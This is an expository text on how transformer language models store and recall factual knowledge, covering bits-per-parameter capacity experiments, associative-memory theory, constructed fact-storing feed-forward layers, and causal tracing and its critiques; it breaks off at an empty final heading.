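The information in stored facts is measured in bits, and choosing one of D equally likely answers takes log₂ D bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, drawing each person's details at random.

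| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also mention a city of work, but this follows from the employer and adds no information. The names add a little, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use. With a million people, this adds log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits per person, which brings the total for the dataset to about 55 million bits.

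A model that has half-learned a fact gets partial credit. If it gives the correct answer a probability of p, the credit is

log₂ D + log₂ p

The credit for a birth city is 7.6 bits at p = 1, 6.6 bits at p = 1/2, and zero at p = 1/200, which is pure guessing. Adding up the credit and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity in bits per parameter. The facts must be random, since otherwise a model could infer some of them from others.

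### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different words, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The result was nearly the same for deep and shallow models. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

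A model can store a fact without being able to use it. When every biography had a single fixed wording, the models still stored almost 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work had found that models trained this way could answer almost no questions about the biographies. When the wording varied, models that were further trained on questions about half of the people could also answer questions about the other half.

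Unhelpful training data reduced capacity much more than any change to the model did. Capacity for useful facts, each seen 100 times in training, fell by a factor of 20 when seven eighths of the text described other random people, too many for the model to learn. Marking each useful text with a special token reduced this drop to a factor of two.

### Shrinking or removing the feed-forward layers

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained new models with altered feed-forward layers. The table compares the new models' capacity per parameter with the standard model's after the same number of presentations.

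| Feed-forward layers | 1,000 presentations | 100 presentations |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the usual size | About the same | About the same |
| Removed | About the same | Less than 67% |
| Gated, as in Llama | About the same | As low as 77% |
| Divided into 32 experts | 77% | 67% |

Removing the feed-forward layers takes away two thirds of each block's weights, so a model of the same width holds far fewer facts in total. But each remaining weight stores as much as before, so attention layers can store facts too. Feed-forward layers have an advantage when a model sees each fact only 100 times, because they seem to learn faster.

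These models never had feed-forward layers, so the experiment doesn't show how a standard model divides its facts between attention and feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the last block from trained models that were nearly full, which could destroy much more than that block's proportional share of the knowledge. They concluded that facts are spread across layers in a complex way, but removing a block may also prevent the model from reading out facts stored elsewhere.

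The result for mixture-of-experts models is relevant to the largest current models. The version with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet it lost less than a quarter of its capacity per parameter after 1,000 presentations. Experts that are unused for most tokens can therefore still store many facts.

### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead of biographies. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model can be used to compress a sequence, because a token it gives probability p needs only −log₂ p bits. The researchers counted the bits saved by compression as memorised.

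As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorised 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 complete sequences. Raising the training precision from 16 to 32 bits increased average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage.

The two experiments measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token of a fixed sequence, and the model only had to continue it from its exact beginning. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and personal details, although their models also had to learn English sentences and recognise the same fact in many wordings. Training also lasted much longer in the random-token experiment, where a dataset of 35,700 sequences would have gone through the model about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 presentations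 of each biography.

Longer training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-block models on bare triples for up to 40,000 presentations and looked for the smallest model that got every fact right. For datasets of at least 1,560 facts, the smallest such models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Requiring perfect recall is stricter than giving partial credit, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

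Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible answers, or about 700,000 bits. The block that learned it had only 4,617 weights. Even at 32 bits each, those weights could hold fewer than 150,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the embeddings, which made up 99% of the parameters. The required width could grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of facts because every new subject brought its own trainable embedding. In the biography experiments, by contrast, names shared a small set of tokens, and embeddings made up only about 3% of a model the size of GPT-2 Small.

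### From bits to gigabytes

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold

8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

The weights take up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, so the facts would fill an eighth of that space. Allen-Zhu and Li compressed trained weights to 8 bits without losing facts, but going down to 4 bits more than halved capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the same model could hold 3.6 gigabytes of random tokens.

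A fact with 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits to store, so 2 gigabytes can hold about 1.6 billion such facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

Real models probably hold less, because they see many facts only a few times and also need their weights for other skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata in 100 passes would take about 1,000 billion parameters. But real facts are not random, and Basareh and colleagues found that models needed less width when some facts followed from others, as when a relation such as "sibling of" holds in both directions.

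### Facts as a sum of outer products

The measurements do not explain how weights can store so much. The simplest theoretical model is a linear associative memory, a single matrix W that turns a vector for the subject into a vector for the answer. Here the subject's vector is called the key and the answer's vector the value. The outer product v·kᵀ is a matrix containing every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. Storing N facts means adding up N of these matrices:

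W = v₁·k₁ᵀ + v₂·k₂ᵀ + … + v_N·k_Nᵀ

Multiplying W by a query q gives

W·q = (k₁·q) · v₁ + (k₂·q) · v₂ + … + (k_N·q) · v_N

The result is a mixture of all stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Only the right value remains if the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, but other facts interfere if the keys overlap.

Suppose the keys are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower, (0.6, 0.8) for the Colosseum and (0.6, −0.8) for the Pantheon. The values are (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. The table shows what happens when the query is the Eiffel Tower.

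| Facts in the memory | W, row by row | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, Colosseum | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Eiffel Tower, Colosseum, Pantheon | (1, 0), (1.2, 0) | 1 | 1.2 |

With two facts, the memory returns the right answer. Adding a third, about the Pantheon, makes it return Rome for the Eiffel Tower, although the Eiffel Tower's own outer product is still in the sum.

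Interference is much weaker in high dimensions, where two random vectors of length 1 have a typical dot product of 1/√d. Each of the other stored facts typically changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/d, because its key and its value each contribute a factor of about 1/√d. These changes have random signs, so N of them add up to about √N/d. With d = 768 and 10,000 facts, that is 0.13, compared with a score of about 1 for the right answer. The sum approaches 1 only when N approaches d², the number of weights in the matrix. The safe limit is somewhat lower, because the right answer must outscore the highest-scoring of thousands of wrong answers.

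Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that such a matrix can store a number of facts proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes random embeddings and a different answer for every subject. If subjects share answers, capacity can fall as low as d. For example, if 768 landmarks are all in Rome, each randomly raises or lowers Rome's score by about 1/√768. Together they typically shift it by about 1, as large as the right answer's score.

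### Either kind of layer can store facts

Nichani and colleagues also proved the result mentioned earlier, that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights if the number of those weights is roughly proportional to the number of facts. In their task, the prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the matching answer.

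In the feed-forward solution, attention finds the subject and the relation and adds their embeddings, and the feed-forward layer turns the sum into an answer. In the attention solution, the subject "France" raises the score of every stored answer about France, and the relation "capital" raises the score of every capital. Only "Paris" gets both increases, so it has the highest score.

This second method requires that no two relations share an answer, a condition that real facts often violate. Suppose someone was born in Vienna and died in Paris. The person's name raises the scores of both cities, and "born in" raises the score of every city where anyone in the dataset was born. Those cities may well include Paris, in which case Vienna and Paris tie.

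The proof also assumes fixed random embeddings and enough attention heads to pick out every subject and relation. In the attention version, the width of the stream must be at least about as large as both the number of relations and the number of possible answers to any one relation. The parameter count is therefore close to the number of facts only if there are at least as many relations as answers per relation. A relation such as "born in", with thousands of possible answers, would make attention store facts less efficiently. The feed-forward version can use a narrower stream, but it needs roughly as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer.

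In experiments with eight possible answers per relation, the number of facts that trained models learned grew in proportion to their total parameters. This held across many ways of dividing those parameters. On a set of 1,024 facts, attention weights could replace feed-forward weights with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as the attention layer was above a minimum size.

### Building a feed-forward layer from a list of facts

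The proof by Nichani and colleagues gives explicit weights, but they are inefficient. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, found a better recipe. It has two stages:

1. An encoder turns each key into a short code for the right answer. Half of its input weights are random, and solving a system of linear equations gives the other half.
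2. A decoder, which is a random matrix, expands the code into a vector that matches the right answer better than any other.

The codes can be short because random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, and the length needed to tell V answers apart grows only with log V. The encoder needs about two weights per fact for each number in the code. For 10,000 facts, producing a 768-dimensional answer directly would take about 15 million weights, compared with 1 million if a code of 50 numbers were enough.

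For F facts with V possible answers, the whole layer needs a number of parameters proportional to

F · log V / ρ²

where ρ, the decodability, measures how easily the answers' vectors can be told apart. Halving ρ quadruples the cost. Specifying F random facts takes F · log₂ V bits, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, no design can grow more slowly than F · log V. The recipe achieves this rate when the answers are well separated.

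The constant factor is large, however. Layers with calculated weights needed about 20 times as many parameters as layers trained by gradient descent to store the same facts. Training the encoder and decoder separately, instead of calculating their weights, reduced the gap to a factor of four.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues also changed the transformer to get it to use the constructed layer. They removed the skip connections so that information could not bypass the layer, and they held the value and output matrices of attention fixed because the model could otherwise have stored the facts there.

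### The Hebbian construction

A simpler recipe followed in July 2026. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, return to the sum of outer products but apply it to the activations of the feed-forward layer's neurons:

φ(x) = (A·x) ⊙ (G·x)

FFN(x) = B · φ(x), with B = v₁·φ(k₁)ᵀ + … + v_F·φ(k_F)ᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A and G are random, so only B depends on the facts, and computing B takes no training. Memories of this type are called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

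The hidden layer reduces interference. With enough neurons, the match between two keys becomes approximately the square of their original dot product, apart from a constant factor. In the example with three landmarks, the overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36, so Rome's score for the Eiffel Tower falls from 1.2 to 0.72. Paris again has the highest score, 1.

Garcia and colleagues proved that, for random embeddings, the right answer leads every rival by at least

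1 − C · √(F · log F / (m · d))

where m is the number of neurons and C is a constant. The number of weights, which is proportional to m · d, therefore has to grow in proportion to F · log F. This is the best possible rate when there are as many possible answers as facts.

A small lead is enough when the layer receives the exact key. In a transformer, attention mixes in traces of other tokens, so the lead must be large enough to allow for an imprecise query. In tests, a layer could store every fact correctly in isolation while the transformer around it still made mistakes. When tested on its own, the best version of the construction, which also calculates A and G from the facts, needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer. Inside a one-block transformer, it needed at most three times as many.

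### What the constructions prove

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training could produce quite different ones. Trained layers are much smaller than the constructed ones, which suggests that training produces more efficient weights.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that almost any feed-forward layer can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory, after a correction for correlations between its neurons. Like the key-value form of linear layers, this result is too general to show which facts, if any, a layer has stored.

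The possibility results also apply to both kinds of layer, so they cannot show which kind a trained model uses. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues list two questions for future work: how pretrained language models store facts, and how attention and feed-forward layers share the task in models with many blocks.

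## What does causal tracing show about where facts are recalled?

Causal tracing is a way to find the vectors that matter to a particular fact by intervening on a trained model while it answers. Meng and colleagues damaged the model's information about the subject, then restored internal vectors to see which ones brought the answer back.

### The three runs

The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

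1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt. The researchers save the residual vector at every token position after every block.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model still receives the rest of the prompt, but little usable information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace one vector, at one position and depth, with its saved value. Everything after that point runs as usual.

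The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and the results are averages over ten random draws per prompt. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings disrupted the model too little to produce a measurable gap.

Let P be the probability of the correct object. Then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

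The average indirect effect is the mean of the indirect effect over many facts. For the Space Needle prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.401, its indirect effect would be 0.400, or 43% of the total. If the same vector had indirect effects of 0.02 and 0 for two other facts, the average would be 0.14, which is not close to any of the three values.

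### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model has 48 blocks, which they number from 0 to 47. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoration worked best at two sites. The late site is at the final token in the upper layers, where an effect is inevitable because the model computes its prediction from the vector there. The discovery was the early site, at the last subject token in the middle layers, well before the model has to produce an answer.

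The researchers also restored only what the feed-forward layers, or only what the attention layers, had added to the stream, to separate their effects. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

| What they restored | Position | Centre of the peak | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual vector | Last subject token | Layer 15 | 8.7 points |
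| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last subject token | Layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | Not given | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Final token | Layer 32 | About 8 points |

The first figure is uncertain because, according to the paper's appendix, restoring the vector after layer 15 raised the average probability to 15.0%, which would be an effect of only about 6.5 percentage points. Whichever figure is correct, feed-forward outputs had about four times the effect of attention outputs at the last subject token, while attention was important at the end of the prompt.

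Some facts did not follow the average pattern. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first in the name. Recall of Mitsubishi Electric's Tokyo headquarters did not depend on "Electric", and recall of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame".

### The severing test

A restored vector can affect the answer in two ways. Attention heads at later tokens can read it directly, or feed-forward layers at the same token can first process it and add their output. The severing test blocks the second route by restoring a vector at the last subject token as before, but holding all feed-forward outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run.

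When the feed-forward layers were severed, restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers worked nearly as well as before. This is what one would expect if the early vector identifies the subject and the middle feed-forward layers then add information about it. Severing the attention layers at the same token produced no such change.

The attention result is weaker evidence than it looks. While the vector at "Tower" is restored, the one at "Eiffel" is still corrupted, so attention has no clean information to collect from the rest of the name. Severing attention would therefore have little effect even if the model normally needs that information. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, reports such a case in GPT-J, where restoring the earliest attention layers at the last subject token had a strong effect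 but severing attention there did not shift the curve. The paper suggests that these layers assemble the name and are not decisive in recalling facts about it.

### The localised factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle feed-forward layer "accepts inputs that encode a subject, then produces outputs that recall memorized properties" of that subject. The outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the high layers copies their sum to the last token. The hypothesis places a factual association

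- in the feed-forward layers,
- at specific middle layers,
- at the point where the model processes the subject's last token.

They added that the order of the middle layers has no further special role, and conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. The hypothesis therefore assigns facts to a range of layers without requiring each fact to have its own layer.

### From a restored answer to a stored fact

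The hypothesis is about where facts are stored, but causal tracing changes only the vectors in a running model. The vector restored after layer 15 is the sum of the clean embedding and 32 sublayer outputs, any of which could have supplied the fact.

The location of the peak is ambiguous for the same reason. If layer 6 writes the decisive information and attention heads read it from layer 20 onwards, restoring the vector after any layer from 6 to 19 would work equally well. Restoring it later would have less effect, because some heads would already have read the corrupted version. A peak at layer 15 therefore shows that the vector is informative by then and that later layers still have to use it. Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that tracing shows where vectors carry factual information as it accumulates, not where an edit works best.

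Restoring feed-forward outputs is more specific, because it excludes what earlier layers added. But in the clean run, the layers computed those outputs from clean inputs. A layer that only converts "Paris" from one internal format to another could therefore restore the answer just as effectively as one that retrieves "Paris" from its weights.

Restoration also tests whether a component is sufficient to recover the answer in the corrupted run, not whether the intact model needs it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with a small circuit for the words "Nobel Peace". An attention head detects "Nobel", and a neuron combines the head's output with "Peace". Corrupting components one at a time shows that the embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Restoring them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its output already includes the results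 of the other two. Tracing a fact can likewise highlight the last step of a computation over the earlier steps it depends on.

Tracing still has an advantage over probing, which trains a classifier to detect a property in a model's vectors. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) notes that probes cannot show how the detected property affects predictions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that tracing, by contrast, judges what a vector represents almost entirely by how the model uses it. It adds that tracing handles only one fact at a time and needs many simulations for each.

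### Windows of adjacent layers

The feed-forward peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, so it does not isolate the effect of any single layer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) checked whether restoring several layers together also exaggerates the effect. They restored each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL separately, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together.

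| Layers in the window | Peak when restored together, relative to the sum of separate effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak, around layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the difference. Restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from passing through the layers inside it. Several layers may also do something together that none can do alone.

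Measuring effects in probability adds to the difference between a window's effect and the sum of its layers' separate effects. Suppose the correct object starts at 1% and each of five layers raises its logit by 1, with all other logits fixed. One layer alone raises the probability to 2.7%, so the five separate effects sum to about 8 points. Together, the layers raise it to 60%, an effect of 59 points. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda found that, across the metrics they tried, including logit differences, windows usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

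The amplification is compatible with the hypothesis that information builds up over several layers. But because of it, a tall, smooth peak is poor evidence that any single layer in the window is important.

### Noise or a different subject

Noisy embeddings are unlike anything the model encountered in training, so Zhang and Nanda compared them with swapped subjects, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored windows of feed-forward layers at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

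They also found signs that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. In the Mary and John task, certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered the full logit difference when the researchers had swapped the names, but only 49% of it when they had added noise.

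The two methods also measure different things. The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower are both famous European landmarks, so swapping one for the other leaves much of that general information in place, and restoration only has to supply what distinguishes Paris from Rome. Noise removes the general information too, so some of its larger peak may come from layers that determine what kind of thing the subject is. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects where suitable pairs exist, but they do not call the noise results illusory, and swapping gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J.

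The choice of metric also affects where causal tracing locates factual recall. The comparison used the ratio of the total effect at the last subject token to the total effect at the middle tokens of the subject's name.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit differences as the measure, the middle subject tokens had a larger total effect than the last one. The last subject token therefore stands out partly as a result of measuring effects as probabilities instead.

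In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tried a third kind of corruption. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant vector, trained so that the model does as well as possible once the tested component is restored. The constant contains no information about the particular subject, and the training is meant to keep it from misleading the model as noise can.

This gave sharper results for attention in GPT-2 XL. At the final token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% on their own, so it is not always necessary to restore a window of layers. At the subject's tokens, attention had clear effects in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to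 30, whereas with noise its effects were only slight across most of the model. The late attention effect is therefore more robust to a change of corruption method than the early feed-forward peak is to a swapped subject.

### Different facts and different wordings

An average over 1,000 facts can have a clear peak even if many individual facts do not peak there. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, using windows of five feed-forward layers. For many of these facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, with some peaks at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

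The layer can also change with the wording of a single fact. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) showed this by tracing several prompts in GPT-2 XL with *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts.

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
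| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Because of the attention mask, the clean vectors at the name and everything the feed-forward layers add there are identical in the two prompts at every layer. If both peaks are at the name, the move from layer 16 to layer 20 cannot mean that the model retrieved the fact from different weights at the name. The difference must come from how the model uses those vectors in the rest of the prompt, or from the random noise.

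In the two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" entered the top ten logit-lens tokens at layer 3 in one and layer 2 in the other, far below the traced layers. Benz and colleagues attribute this to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because the early appearance vanished when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. An early appearance in the logit lens is therefore not a reliable sign of where the model retrieved the fact.

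In a few hand-picked prompts, Benz and colleagues found that traces tended to fall in a similar region of the model but did not reliably identify a single layer. They say firm conclusions would need a larger study.

### Newer models

The two sites also appear in other models. Meng and colleagues found them in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peaks were at different layers. Friedman and Song repeated the traces and the severing test in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 blocks. The difference between severing feed-forward layers and severing attention layers was largest at layers 3 to 10.

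*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. All four models tested had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in feed-forward layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention layers. The early peak was weaker in the masked diffusion models, which suggests that recall is more spread out in those models. Early attention layers also made a smaller contribution in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights.

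A more demanding test is to find which blocks have to process the subject at all. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model. They first froze the subject's vectors after a given block, so later blocks could not change them. On average, the model still gave the right answer when they froze the vectors after block 4.6 of 32 in Llama and block 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

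The researchers then looked for the smallest set of blocks that could produce the answer. Blocks in the set processed the correct subject, such as Angela Merkel, while the skipped blocks received vectors from a different subject, such as Bill Gates.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps needed, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts for which the set skipped at least one block | 33% | 79% |
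| Facts for which a second, different set also worked | 80% | 83% |
| Facts for which the set's final vectors alone were not enough | 45% | 56% |

The last row shows that for about half of the facts, later parts of the model also needed the subject's vectors from earlier in the computation, so causal tracing that restores the vectors from a single depth would leave out something necessary. The second sets were longer and ended deeper in the model, on average at block 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether the models use these alternative sets in an undisturbed run, and their step-by-step search may have missed others.

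## How does the model get from a name to the answer?

Causal tracing singles out the last subject token and the final token, but it doesn't show what happens in between. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
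2. Attention carries information about the relation to the final token.
3. In later layers, attention at the final token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the vector at "Tower" would first acquire associations such as "Paris", "iron" and "1889". The vector at "of" would then represent a request for a city, and attention heads would use it to pick out "Paris". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a version of this account as canonical.

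### The relation arrives before the subject

Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completes correctly. They blocked chosen attention links by setting their scores to −∞ before the softmax. This gives each link a weight of zero, so information can no longer pass directly from that position to the final token. They blocked links in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because otherwise the information could pass through a layer next to the blocked one.

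Blocking the final token's links to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its links to the rest of the prompt reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This difference in layers held whether the prompt mentioned the subject or the relation first. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test in English and other languages, and the important links were in layers 10 to 20 for both.

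*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order in four newer models by moving the final token's vector from one prompt to another. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France. If a vector from a prompt about the language of France changes the answer to "French", that vector controls the relation. If a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo", that vector also controls which country the answer is about. The table shows the first layer at which each kind of transfer succeeded more than 40% of the time and did so again at the next layer tested.

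| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

With a stricter threshold of 50%, the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, but the order stayed the same. Information about the subject was available much earlier at the subject's own position, since swapping the vector at the country's name changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers. The delay therefore comes from moving the information to the final token. But the prompts were short and regular, and several of the eight types asked for plurals or verb forms instead of facts.

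### What the subject's vector contains

To study the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token. They measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The rate was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's token embeddings.

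They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that position in GPT-2 XL and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing early feed-forward outputs reduced the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

The attributes rate measures association more than factual knowledge. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok". The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, so part of the rise in the rate could reflect a change of format. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate still increased in the last few layers, where the lens works better.

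For the third step, they decoded what each attention layer adds at the final token. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's top token was the model's answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject cut the attention-layer figure to 30.2%.

Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked token. Extraction also depends on the enrichment. When the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, successful extraction fell by up to half.

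### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain enrichment neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Names suit this study because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies Michael Jordan.

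The Google DeepMind team found that attention in layers 0 and 1 first joins the parts of the name by copying the earlier name tokens to the last one. The feed-forward layers from 2 to 6 then act as a lookup table that turns the combined name into a vector containing the sport. Finally, a few attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the output.

The team tested this description by simplifying the model one part at a time. They first replaced everything after the lookup with a single linear calculation derived from the weights of the layer-16 head and the output rows for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the text before the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages. Accuracy was still 94% if the lookup included enough feed-forward layers, and 85% if it stopped at layer 6.

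The model therefore retrieves the sport from the name alone, before it reads any question about the sport, as the first of the three steps requires. The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well it does this, since random guessing would be right a third of the time and the model may have guessed correctly by luck for some of the selected athletes.

### Why the lookup resisted explanation

A purely linear layer could not do this job. Suppose it gives each first name and each surname a basketball score and adds the two. Then

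score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four parts. If the two real players score 1 each, the two invented names also average 1. A neuron can avoid the problem if its bias keeps it inactive unless both names are present, as in the earlier example with "Eiffel" and "Tower".

Google DeepMind's researchers found evidence against the simplest hypothesis, which was that many such neurons each recognise full names and supply everything the model knows about those people. If that were true, the same neurons should matter for every fact about a given person. The researchers disabled the neurons one at a time and tested nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another, except for a moderate correlation between the years of Jordan's NBA draft and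 an Olympic appearance. Cutting the connections between the five feed-forward layers also damaged recall, so later layers build on what earlier ones compute.

The other hypothesis was that the first layers scramble each name into a nearly random code and later layers look up the code. Scrambling would explain how the model stops "Michael Jordan" from resembling "Michael Smith". But a random code would contain no information about sport, and a simple classifier could identify the sport more accurately at each successive layer. A weaker version, in which the early layers scramble names and also retrieve some information, fits the results but is hard to test.

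One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia pages.

The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. They could identify which layers perform it and what those layers output, but not how individual neurons combine to store 1,500 athletes' sports. This may be partly because no general rule links names to sports, so a network that memorises the pairs need not contain any intermediate steps that a person would recognise.

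### Recall as a sum of partial signals

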